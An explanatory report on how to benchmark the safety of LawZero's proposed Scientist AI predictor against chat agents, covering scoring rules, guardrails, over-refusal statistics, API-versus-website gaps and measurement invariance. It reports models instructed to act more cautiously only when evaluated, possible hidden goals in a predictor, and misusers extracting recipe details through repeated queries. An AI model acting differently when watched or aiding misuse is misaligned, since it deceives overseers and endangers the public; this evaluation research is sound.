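# Comparing the safety of AI systems that take different inputs and give different outputs

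## The two kinds of system and what a benchmark asks of them

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests for AI systems, with a rule for grading the results. Researchers use benchmarks to find out whether one system is safer than another, or whether a new version is less safe than the old one. A typical safety benchmark is designed for a system that reads instructions and replies in words or carries out actions.

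A *predictor* takes a statement, usually with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. A *chat agent* is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions; it replies in text and may use tools to act. A system's *interface* is the form in which it receives questions and is allowed to answer them. Two systems with different interfaces cannot take the same test until someone translates the questions, the answers or both, and how they do so can change a score as much as a real difference in safety can.

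### How a benchmark produces a score

Each test question or situation is an *item*. The evaluator gives the item to the system, records the output and grades it. The grade may come from an answer key, a program that checks what the system did, or a second language model acting as judge. The evaluator then averages the grades over all the items, and people compare these averages.

*SciTrace* (2026), a test of safety measures for AI research assistants, follows this routine. It uses SciSafetyBench, which contains 240 high-risk scientific tasks and 120 tasks about the risks of using scientific tools. A judge model gives a safety score from 1 to 5. The paper also reports the percentage of requests that the assistant rejected and the percentage of its tool calls that were safe. These three measures may rank a group of assistants in different orders. They also apply only to certain kinds of output.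 For example, a system that only returns figures such as 0.12 makes no tool calls, so its percentage of safe tool calls can't be calculated.

Many benchmarks report their results as a single percentage. *SafetyDrift* (2026) summarises an earlier one, Agent-SafetyBench, which tested 16 agents in 349 simulated environments and found that none scored above 60%. The agents are old by now, and the figure is useful mainly as an example of this kind of result. It depends on what was counted as safe in each environment, but does not show those decisions.

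### Chat agents

Developers train chat agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini in two stages, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes. The model first learns to imitate human writing by predicting the next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. The developer then rewards it for answers that users approve of. The finished system accepts almost any text and returns text. With tools attached, it can also send emails, query databases and run code.

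LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, objects to this way of training AI systems. Its researchers argue that imitation and approval-seeking can give a system goals that nobody intended, leading to flattery or, more seriously, deception. LawZero has a stake in that argument because it is developing an alternative. A fair benchmark would be one way to test the argument.

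### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI as the alternative, a system that would explain the world rather than act in it. Its central component is the Predictor. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05.

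A single probability can hardly be right or wrong by itself. A forecast of a 0.05 chance of rain may still have been reasonable if it rains. The test is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Among many statements given a probability of 0.05, about 5% should turn out to be true.

The Predictor's input must be a claim that can be true or false, so "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualifies but "Hello!" does not. The Predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, so its answer depends only on the statement and context in the current query. A chat agent also uses the earlier turns of its conversation.

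**Sorting the training text.** The designers want the Predictor to learn from human writing without assuming that what people write is true. They therefore plan to convert every source into one of two kinds of record before training, a step they call *contextualization*. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose list of frequently asked questions claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training record asserts only that the society made this claim in 2025. The Predictor must use all the other data to assign a probability to the claim itself.

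In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues illustrate the expected benefit by supposing that somebody flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model that learns by imitating text would become more likely to produce the sentence, while a Predictor with sorted data would mostly learn more about the people who write such things. This works only if the Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in fields where it has seen few direct measurements and many opinions. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption and suggest checking it with matched pairs of questions, one about the claim and one about what people say.

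**The training target.** In training, the Predictor should come as close as possible to a *Bayesian posterior*. The idea is to begin with a broad range of possible explanations of the world, each with a starting probability, and then to reweight them by how well they account for the data. If P₀ stands for the starting probabilities and D for the sorted dataset, the target answer for a statement y in context x is

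P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

The Predictor can estimate this in one quick pass. It can also use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to those statements, and the system averages over several such sets. Training never rewards an answer for what happens in the world after somebody receives it. The designers call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the starting probabilities, the data and the kind of model. Such an answer can still be wrong, because the data may be thin or the computation too short.

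The guardrail withholds answers that are too dangerous to release, even if they are true. In LawZero's example, a user submits the statement that steps X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work. Before anyone sees that figure, the system estimates how likely its release is to cause an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. That estimate is 30%, which is far too high for a toxin, so the user receives "noprediction" instead of a number.

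The comparison behind that decision is between releasing the answer and withholding it. Bengio and colleagues measure the added harm in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

added harm = logit P(harm if released) − logit P(harm if withheld).

The system withholds the answer when the added harm reaches a limit α. LawZero's example doesn't include the probability of harm without a release, so suppose it is 5%. The added harm is then logit(0.30) − logit(0.05), or about 2.1, and if α is 1, the system withholds the answer. If the probability without a release were 29%, the added harm would be only about 0.05, and the system would release the same answer despite the same 30% risk. The log-odds scale is also sensitive to rare disasters. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds about 2.3, slightly more than the rise from 5% to 30%.

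The Predictor itself never returns "noprediction". The *scaffold*, ordinary program code around the Predictor, makes that substitution and would also handle any searching or tool use. Testing "the Scientist AI" could therefore mean testing the Predictor alone or with its scaffold. On the toxin item, the Predictor alone answers 0.55, while the Predictor with its scaffold abstains.

### How far the design has come

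LawZero has so far published mostly argument. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues argues formally, from stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden goals. It does not cover human misuse or the safety of larger agents built on top of it. The paper specifies contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", listing what the sorting must achieve without giving a finished procedure. Testing how well the sorting works, and how cautious the resulting Predictor is, remains future work.

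The missing procedure matters because hard cases are easy to find. LawZero counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement in its general account. But the formal definition admits only measurements, executed computations and proofs, and Bengio and colleagues elsewhere class published scientific theories as things that somebody said. A well-established finding could apparently be classed either as a fact or as something somebody said, and somebody will have to decide which before training on real text.

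Development is under way. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. LawZero (2026) also announced that in September Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

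As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published safety benchmark that compares a Scientist AI with chat agents. LawZero's research page listed none on 25 November. That page is incomplete (it also left out the July paper), so it is weak evidence on its own, but there is also no finished system to test. A benchmark may follow, since LawZero (2025) reported a grant from the Gates Foundation for work that includes safety benchmarks.

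The first comparisons may well use a stand-in for the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues intend to train the Predictor from scratch, but they accept that a language model retrained on sorted data with the Scientist AI's objective could supply evidence about the approach. This hybrid would have the Predictor's interface but share much of a chat agent's training, so its score would be only indirect evidence about the real design.

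### Why a token probability is not a probability of truth

Language models compute probabilities of how a text will continue. As LawZero points out, these differ from the probabilities a predictor gives, so a chat agent is not just a predictor with a friendlier interface.

If a flat-Earth forum post begins "As we all know, the Earth is", a good language model gives a high probability to "flat" as the next word, because that is how such posts continue. A good predictor gives the statement "the Earth is flat" a probability near zero. Both probabilities are correct, and it would be a mistake to design a benchmark that treats the first as the model's view of the Earth's shape.

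Scoring the whole sentence does not help. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

p(sentence) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

If a sentence has ten tokens, each with probability 0.3, the product of those probabilities is about 0.000006, whether or not the sentence is true. Longer sentences get smaller products. A paraphrase gets a different product even though it is true in exactly the same circumstances. The products for a sentence and its negation also need not add up to 1, unlike the probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false.

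In principle, one could recover a language model's next-token probabilities from the Predictor, because "The next word in this post is 'flat'" is itself a statement that can be true or false. One would ask the Predictor for the probability of each such statement. Bengio and colleagues make this argument to show that their data format need not throw information away, but they have not yet demonstrated it in practice.

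An evaluator can ask a chat agent how likely it is to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the agent may write "about 5%". That reply is about the weather and may be a good forecast, but the agent produced it as text, and nothing in the format guarantees that its percentages are consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets out tests for this. One looks for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Another measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the correct Bayesian answer in problems where that answer is known. The Predictor needs the same checks. Bengio and colleagues concede that in practice it will never represent a fully consistent set of probabilities.

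### One proposed upload, put to both systems

*Example.* A company uses an AI agent to handle customer support. While working on a complaint, the agent proposes to upload a file of customer records to an address outside the company's network. The company wants a second system to check the upload before it happens.

This is close to the first use LawZero has in mind for the Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. The predictor would receive the facts of the case as context (the complaint, the contents of the file, what the company knows about the address) and a statement such as "this upload will expose customers' data to someone with no right to see it". It might return a probability of 0.12.

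A chat agent would receive the same facts as a message, with a request to check the proposal. It might reply that the upload looks unsafe and explain why, ask who owns the address, or decline to discuss customer records. If the evaluator has given it the tools, it could also cancel the upload or carry it out.

A benchmark must convert each of these outputs into a score. A probability of 0.12 blocks the upload if the company's *threshold*, the probability above which it stops an action, is 0.10, but not if the threshold is 0.50. The chat agent's "unsafe" already reflects a threshold, but nobody outside knows what it is. A refusal or a "noprediction" leaves the upload undecided. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer, or *abstention*, is cautious, which is true when nothing happens without approval. But if the company's software sends the file unless somebody objects, an abstention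 lets the file out. Whoever designs the benchmark must also decide how many points an abstention should earn.

The scoring rule can even decide which system wins. Suppose there are two proposed uploads. One goes to a data thief and the other to the company's own auditor, who is entitled to the file. The predictor returns 0.12 for the thief and 0.03 for the auditor. The chat agent calls both uploads unsafe. The figures are invented, and the outputs stay the same in every row:

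| Scoring rule | Predictor | Chat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block at 0.10 or more; count both uploads | 2 of 2 correct | 1 of 2 correct |
| Block at 0.50 or more; count both uploads | 1 of 2 correct | 1 of 2 correct |
| Block at 0.50 or more; count only the harmful upload | 0 of 1 correct | 1 of 1 correct |

The predictor wins under the first rule, ties under the second and loses under the third. Each rule is defensible. A company that handles medical records might care about leaks but very little about delays to its auditor, so it would have reason to look only at harmful uploads. But it would probably not choose a threshold of 0.50, and an evaluator who chose that threshold for the company would have determined the result before running the test.

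Real benchmarks sometimes count only harmful cases. In the larger part of SciSafetyBench, for example, every task is high-risk, so an assistant can get a high rejection rate either by recognising danger or by refusing everything.

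## Choosing a safety property and drawing the boundary of each system

"Safety" can mean refusing dangerous requests, recognising danger, telling the truth or several other things, and a system may be good at one and bad at another. For example, a system that refuses everything would be no use for checking the company's upload. Anyone comparing a predictor with a chat agent must therefore choose which property to measure. They must also decide which parts of each system to include in the test, since a filter or a hidden instruction can change the score.

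### Several properties under one name

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Models earn points on five of the benchmarks by refusing harmful requests, and on a sixth, OR-Bench-Hard, by answering requests that only look harmful. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer incorrectly, and Health-ORSC contains health questions where the harm depends on context.

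The researchers scored each model on each benchmark using item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for how hard each item is. They then ran a *factor analysis* on the 134 models with complete results, to find a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. If safety were one property, the first factor alone should explain most of the differences.

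The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The name "strictness" fits because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01), so knowing how often a model refuses is almost no help in predicting whether its answers are true.

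These results make an average over all eight benchmarks hard to interpret. More of the benchmarks reward refusing than reward answering, so a developer can raise a model's average by making it refuse more of everything. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raises the average correlation among the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78, but the combined score then gives points for refusing harmless requests, which makes it a better measure of strictness than of safety.

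It is more certain that there is more than one factor than that there are exactly three, because some of the statistical criteria favoured two. The factor labels are also imprecise. Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, ended up in the truthfulness group, and AdvBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, joined Health-ORSC under contextual harm. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks whose graders search the reply for set phrases, so their shared factor may partly reflect the grading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the labels as summaries of the pattern, not as validated properties.

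Training that improves one of these properties can also weaken others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which methods that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A comparison that covers only one property could therefore favour a system whose developer improved that property but weakened the rest.

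### What each property means for a predictor

That study tested all 192 systems as chat models. Some of the properties apply fairly easily to a predictor, but others have no counterpart unless the evaluator adds the scaffold and the guardrail.

| Property | Failure in a chat agent | Failure in the predictor alone | Failure in the predictor with scaffold and guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Gives false answers | Gives badly calibrated probabilities | The same, among the answers it releases |
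| Recognition of harm | Calls a dangerous action safe | Gives a dangerous action a low probability of harm | The same |
| Sycophancy | Changes its answer to please the user | Moves its probability too far towards the user's opinion | The same |
| Over-refusal | Refuses harmless requests | No counterpart | Returns "noprediction" for harmless statements |
| Help to misusers | Supplies dangerous instructions | Confirms which instructions would work | Confirms those that the guardrail lets through |
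| Harmful action | Does damage with its tools | No counterpart | Does damage, if the scaffold can act |

The easiest property to compare is how well the systems recognize harm. Both can receive the facts about the upload and judge whether it will expose customers' data, but they need the same definition of harm. In the Scientist AI design, people specify the harmful event in words, while a chat agent deciding whether an upload is "safe" may apply its own standard. If an evaluator gives the definition to only one system, the test partly measures whether the other can guess it.

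A system can recognize harmful actions without intending to avoid them, so recognition and action need separate tests. LawZero points out that the Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle. A chat agent may correctly identify an action as harmful in a test and then carry it out when it has the tools.

For truthfulness, the evaluator can turn each question into statements whose truth is known. A chat agent fails by asserting a false statement, and a predictor fails by being badly calibrated. Either failure shows inaccuracy but does not necessarily show dishonesty, because a system can give a wrong answer when it has too little information. The evaluator can't distinguish such an error from an attempt to mislead using only an answer key.

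**Sycophancy** takes more care to test, because a user's opinion can be evidence, so a change in the answer is not always a fault. One test is to ask for a probability, add "I believe the upload is harmless" to the context and ask again. LawZero expects that such a phrase would not make the guarded Predictor sycophantic. But if the user manages the company's network and says that the address belongs to the auditor, the system should lower its estimate of the risk.

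One solution is to ask a third time, attributing the same opinion to somebody else with the same knowledge. Suppose the predictor gives the upload a 0.12 probability of harm at first, 0.07 when a network manager elsewhere in the company calls it harmless, and 0.03 when the user, also a network manager, does so. The drop from 0.12 to 0.07 is a response to evidence. The further drop is the sycophantic part:

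P(harm | another manager's opinion) − P(harm | user's opinion) = 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04.

The same three questions work for a chat agent that states probabilities. With an agent that replies only "safe" or "unsafe", the evaluator needs many items to measure how often the user's opinion reverses the verdict. The items should also concern facts. Many sycophancy tests instead use moral questions, such as who behaved badly in a quarrel, and Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth.

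**Over-refusal** cannot be tested on the predictor alone, because the predictor returns a number for every valid statement. It may give a harmless upload a high probability of harm, but that is an error in recognising harm, not a refusal. Once the evaluator adds the guardrail, the system can withhold answers to harmless statements, so over-refusal can be tested.

**Help to misusers** has a counterpart for the predictor. A typical test item asks a chat agent for dangerous instructions. The predictor can't accept a question, so the evaluator must turn it into a statement such as "steps X, Y and Z will produce the toxin". The user then has to supply the steps, and the predictor's number seems to reveal much less than a written recipe would.

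The system can still reveal a lot. Suppose a recipe has ten uncertain steps, each with two possible versions, which makes 1,024 combinations to try in a laboratory. If the system can judge the versions one at a time, a misuser could choose between them with 20 queries. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that the system could return the intermediate statements behind an answer, such as the sketch of a proof. If the query is dangerous, those statements might contain the details the user was missing. The test should therefore count everything that reaches the user and allow for repeated queries.

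Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse the Scientist AI and say access will need restrictions. For a public version, they suggest allowing only factual queries and blocking questions about how agents would behave. Otherwise, a user could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position and get a chemist's advice from a system designed only to predict.

**Harmful action** also has no direct counterpart in the predictor alone, because the predictor cannot upload a file. Its answers can still affect people who read them. A forecast that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. Sometimes two different forecasts would each come true if published. In the Scientist AI design, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can audit. A test of harmful action could examine that choice, along with any tools the scaffold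 controls.

### Why "not applicable" is not a safe result

It is tempting to give the predictor full marks for harmful action, since it never deletes a file or sends an email. By that reasoning a pocket calculator would be one of the safest AI systems in the world. The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose a chat agent scores 0.75 on each of the six properties, while a predictor scores 0.70 on the four that apply to it. With full marks for the other two, the predictor's average is

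(4 × 0.70 + 2 × 1.00) / 6 = 0.80.

The predictor now scores higher than the chat agent, although it did worse on every property that both systems could be tested on. Giving the predictor zeros for the missing properties would be no fairer, because that would lower its average to about 0.47 by counting failures that never happened. The evaluator should compare the systems on the four shared properties and mark the other two "not applicable" for the predictor.

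A system with no way to act can do less damage, and Fornasiere and colleagues count limited *affordances*, meaning a small range of available actions, among the reasons to expect the Scientist AI to be safe. But a chat agent without tools has much the same advantage, so scoring the predictor as safer for having no tools would credit it for a restriction that anyone could place on the chat agent. It is better to describe each system's available actions without scoring them, and to give both systems the same ones when testing action.

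A safety property that doesn't apply to the predictor alone may apply once somebody uses it. For example, if the predictor approves another agent's uploads, the two together can leak customer data. A "not applicable" result for the predictor then doesn't measure the company's risk, so the company needs to test the whole arrangement.

### What a benchmark cannot test in the Scientist AI claim

LawZero's main safety claim concerns a property that is missing from the table: whether training gives the Predictor hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. The comparison is with a system that always abstains. They then prove a bound:

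P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

To find R, one would take Predictors with random starting settings and group them by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

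Besides misuse, the bound does not cover hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, or mistakes caused by too little data or computation. A benchmark mostly detects mistakes, whatever their cause. If the Predictor gives the data thief's upload only a 0.02 probability of harm, the customers are in danger whether the cause was too little data or a hidden goal. That failure matters when deciding whether to use the system, but it does not refute the claim about goals.

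Benchmarks also differ from Bengio and colleagues in what they count as a mistake. A benchmark's answer key records what is true, while Bengio and colleagues measure danger against the best estimate that the training data would support. If nothing in the data reveals a hazard, a Predictor that misses it can count as safe under their definition and still get the benchmark question wrong.

Passing the benchmark is weak evidence too. The claim covers all the Predictors that training might produce, and a benchmark usually tests one of them. It also averages over separate items, whereas the feared behaviour is a pattern across many queries. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve about 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors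 were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors could easily share a cause. For example, a Predictor that misjudged one kind of manipulation might approve thousands of similar replies, even if it had no hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues propose a more direct test: train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training loss. They note that finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

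Patterns across items can also help detect when a single system is more cautious because it is being evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told chat models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied only to one category of harm, and in others only when a trigger phrase appeared. A statistic for detecting unlikely combinations of passes and failures flagged 90% of the one-category runs and 97% of the trigger runs, but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. These models were all following a simple instruction, and one that had learned to hide its behaviour might be much harder to detect.

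### Bare models and complete products

Most safety benchmarks would exclude a predictor. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, limited its early benchmark to models trained for open-ended conversation and left out guardrails for simplicity (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). Its later benchmark tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, with a single prompt and a single reply in each test (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

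Evaluators have since included other kinds of system to a limited extent. MLCommons's results page lists "bare models" separately from "AI systems", which may include guardrails and filters. The June 2026 run of *Responsible AI Bench*, a project by Singapore's GovTech, covered 68 models and 8 guardrails. A guardrail that sorts content into safe and unsafe resembles a predictor in its interface much more than a chatbot does.

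A test can admit such a system and still be unsuitable for it. The 192 "chat models" that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested include Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier for labelling text as safe or unsafe. Its correct output for a harmful request is "unsafe". A grader that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would find none and could record the correct label as a failure to refuse.

For chat agents, the choice between testing a bare model and a complete product measurably affects the results. Evaluators usually send their prompts through an *API*, a channel that lets one program use another. Most of the public uses a website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford team sent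 the same questions from nine benchmarks both ways to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, running each question five times.

Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the products. The average gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it varied much more between benchmarks. The largest gap, 28.4 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, came from a sycophancy test. The test presents two versions of a personal conflict, with right and wrong reversed in the second, and counts how often the system sides with the writer both times. An evaluator who used only the API would have thought the Claude product much less sycophantic than it was.

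Testing systems through the website instead of the API can also change which one scores higher. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52. The rankings agreed well where the systems' scores were far apart and poorly where they were close.

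Wang and colleagues opened a new browser session for each run and a new chat for each question, turned off memory and chat history, and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. They switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not switch off search in Gemini, so they asked the model not to use it. They put both sets of replies through the same grading process.

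They also tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the API's answers vary between runs about as much as the website's, but barely affected accuracy. For the five systems tested, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably remove the gap either. The circulated instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, so hidden instructions could still explain part of the gap.

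The audit's main limitation is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that the API and the website ran the same version of a model. Some of the gap may therefore come from different models and not from the software around them. This makes any explanation of the gap less certain, but either cause would be a problem for an evaluator who wants to use an API score as the score of a product. The audit also covered only one type of subscription for each company, and newer systems may have different gaps.

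It would be convenient to subtract 3.4 points from every API score, but a second audit suggests that no fixed correction will work. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and the ChatGPT website. They asked each question three times on each route, with and without web search. These are the percentages of correct answers:

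| Benchmark | Web search | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

With search on, the website did better on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The differences on BBQ were too small to rule out chance. Only four questions ever produced a refusal, and three of those did so in just one of three runs. So even "ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant" doesn't fully identify the system under test, and the evaluator also needs to record the route and whether search was on.

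### The predictor with and without its guardrail

The boundary matters at least as much for the Scientist AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator has 100 statements whose answers would help someone misusing the system and 100 harmless ones. The predictor alone answers all 200, and it assigns a probability on the correct side of 0.5 to 60 of the dangerous statements and 90 of the harmless ones. The guardrail then withholds 90 of the dangerous answers and 8 of the harmless ones. Of the answers it releases, 6 of the 10 dangerous ones and 83 of the 92 harmless ones are correct.

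| Measure | Predictor alone | Predictor with guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous statements answered | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Harmless statements withheld | Not applicable | 8 of 100 |
| Correct among answers given | 150 of 200 (75%) | 89 of 102 (87%) |

The guardrail prevents most of the misuse but causes some over-refusal. It also appears to raise accuracy by 12 points, although the predictor's estimates have not changed, because the dangerous statements were harder and the guardrail removed most of them from the count. An evaluator who wants to know how well the predictor models the world should test it alone. Measuring the risk to the public requires testing it with the guardrail, since the public would never see the withheld answers.

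Comparing two bare systems, meaning systems without their external filters, can be unfair because one may still have safeguards trained into it. Developers train chat models to refuse, so a chat model keeps much of its caution even without external filters. The Scientist AI design places refusal entirely outside the Predictor, so the Predictor alone has no way to refuse. Testing whether the two bare systems help misusers would therefore mostly show where each developer had put the safeguard. Comparing the complete products is fairer for this property. For recognition of harm, the bare chat model and the Predictor alone are a reasonable pair.

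The evaluator also has to keep the guardrail's settings fixed. Vidgen and colleagues required developers to treat a tested model with a new system prompt as an untested system. The same rule makes sense for α, the guardrail's limit on added harm. Raising α releases more answers, which tends to reduce over-refusal but give misusers more help, so results at one value do not carry over to another.

The guardrail also uses the same Predictor to estimate the harm of releasing an answer, so it is not an independent check. If the Predictor underestimates what people could do with a toxin, the guardrail will make the same error and may let the answer through. Testing the Predictor's harm estimates separately would help show whether a dangerous release came from a bad estimate or from a limit set too high.

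## Measurement invariance: whether a score means the same for both systems

Suppose an evaluator tests how well a predictor and a chat agent recognize harm, with no guardrails or external filters on either. The chat agent gets 73% of the items right and the predictor gets 50%. The predictor may have lost some points because it received the items in a different form from the chat agent. The evaluator can trust the comparison only if the test has *measurement invariance*, which means that systems equal in the measured property have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to.

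The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests, where the groups are usually people of different sexes, countries or languages. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply Meredith's definition from 1993 to AI systems. With θ for the property, X for the test scores and g for the group, it reads

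F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where F is the distribution of the scores, meaning how likely each one is. For anyone who already knows a system's θ, learning its group adds no information about its likely score. The two groups may still have different average scores, because they may differ in θ.

Sühr and colleagues mainly object to giving AI systems tests designed for people, but they also doubt that invariance holds between language models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can therefore raise a model's average score by fine-tuning it on legal texts, but it would be odd to conclude that the model had become more intelligent. A predictor and a chat agent differ in their training far more than two chat agents do.

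### What each level of invariance permits

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, calls the full definition "overly restrictive" and hard to check, since it covers the whole distribution of scores. Researchers usually test weaker conditions, one after another. They start from a simple model of the score on one item:

X = τ + λθ + e.

The intercept τ is the expected score when θ is zero. The loading λ is the number of points that one more unit of the property adds, and e is noise.

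| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What an evaluator may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which property | No numbers, only what the test measures in each group |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Differences and changes within each group |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | The groups' average scores |

Language models can fail at the configural level when they take human questionnaires. Many questionnaires include opposite items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. The correlation between opposite items ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, explained 81–90% of the variation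 in the models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

A questionnaire can have this fault and still look reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three language models took a personality test. Their answers were consistent enough to pass a standard reliability check, but they did not group into the five traits found in people. A safety benchmark with only harmful cases has the same weakness, because a system that calls everything unsafe gives very consistent answers.

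Metric invariance lets an evaluator compare the two systems' improvements. Suppose one unit of θ adds 10 points for both systems, and an update takes the predictor from 50 to 60 points and the chat agent from 73 to 83. Both have improved by one unit. If a unit added only 5 points for the predictor, its 10-point gain would mean it had improved by two units.

The evaluator needs scalar invariance to conclude from scores of 73 and 50 that the chat agent recognizes harm better than the predictor. Without it, the predictor may have a lower intercept, so that it gets fewer points for the same ability.

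### The two-parameter item response model

A straight line suits scores on a scale, but most safety items are pass or fail, and a line would eventually give probabilities above 1. *Item response theory*, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to 192 chat models, uses an S-shaped curve instead. In its two-parameter version, the probability P that a system passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

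- **θ** is the system's level of the property, here its ability to recognize harm.
- **b** is the item's *difficulty*, on the same scale as θ. A system with θ equal to b passes half the time.
- **a** is the item's *discrimination*, or how steeply the chance of passing rises as θ increases. An item with a high a separates systems just below its difficulty from systems just above it.
- **σ** turns any number into a probability: σ(0) is 0.50, σ(1) is about 0.73 and σ(2) is about 0.88.

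An item's discrimination (a) corresponds to its loading, and its difficulty (b) corresponds to its intercept. Average scores are therefore comparable if each item has the same a and b for both groups.

*Example.* A predictor and a chat agent are equally good at recognizing harm, with θ = 1. An item describes the upload of customer records as a role-play, in which a security officer in a story inspects the file. Chat agents see many such scenes in training, and for them the item has a = 1 and b = 0. The evaluator has to turn the scene into a statement for the predictor, perhaps "the officer would be right to block this upload". It is now less clear whether the statement is about the story or about a real file, and this raises the difficulty for the predictor to b = 1. The chances of passing are

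chat agent: σ(1 × (1 − 0)) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73
predictor: σ(1 × (1 − 1)) = σ(0) = 0.50.

Over many items like this one, the two systems have expected scores of 73% and 50%, although they are equally good at what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

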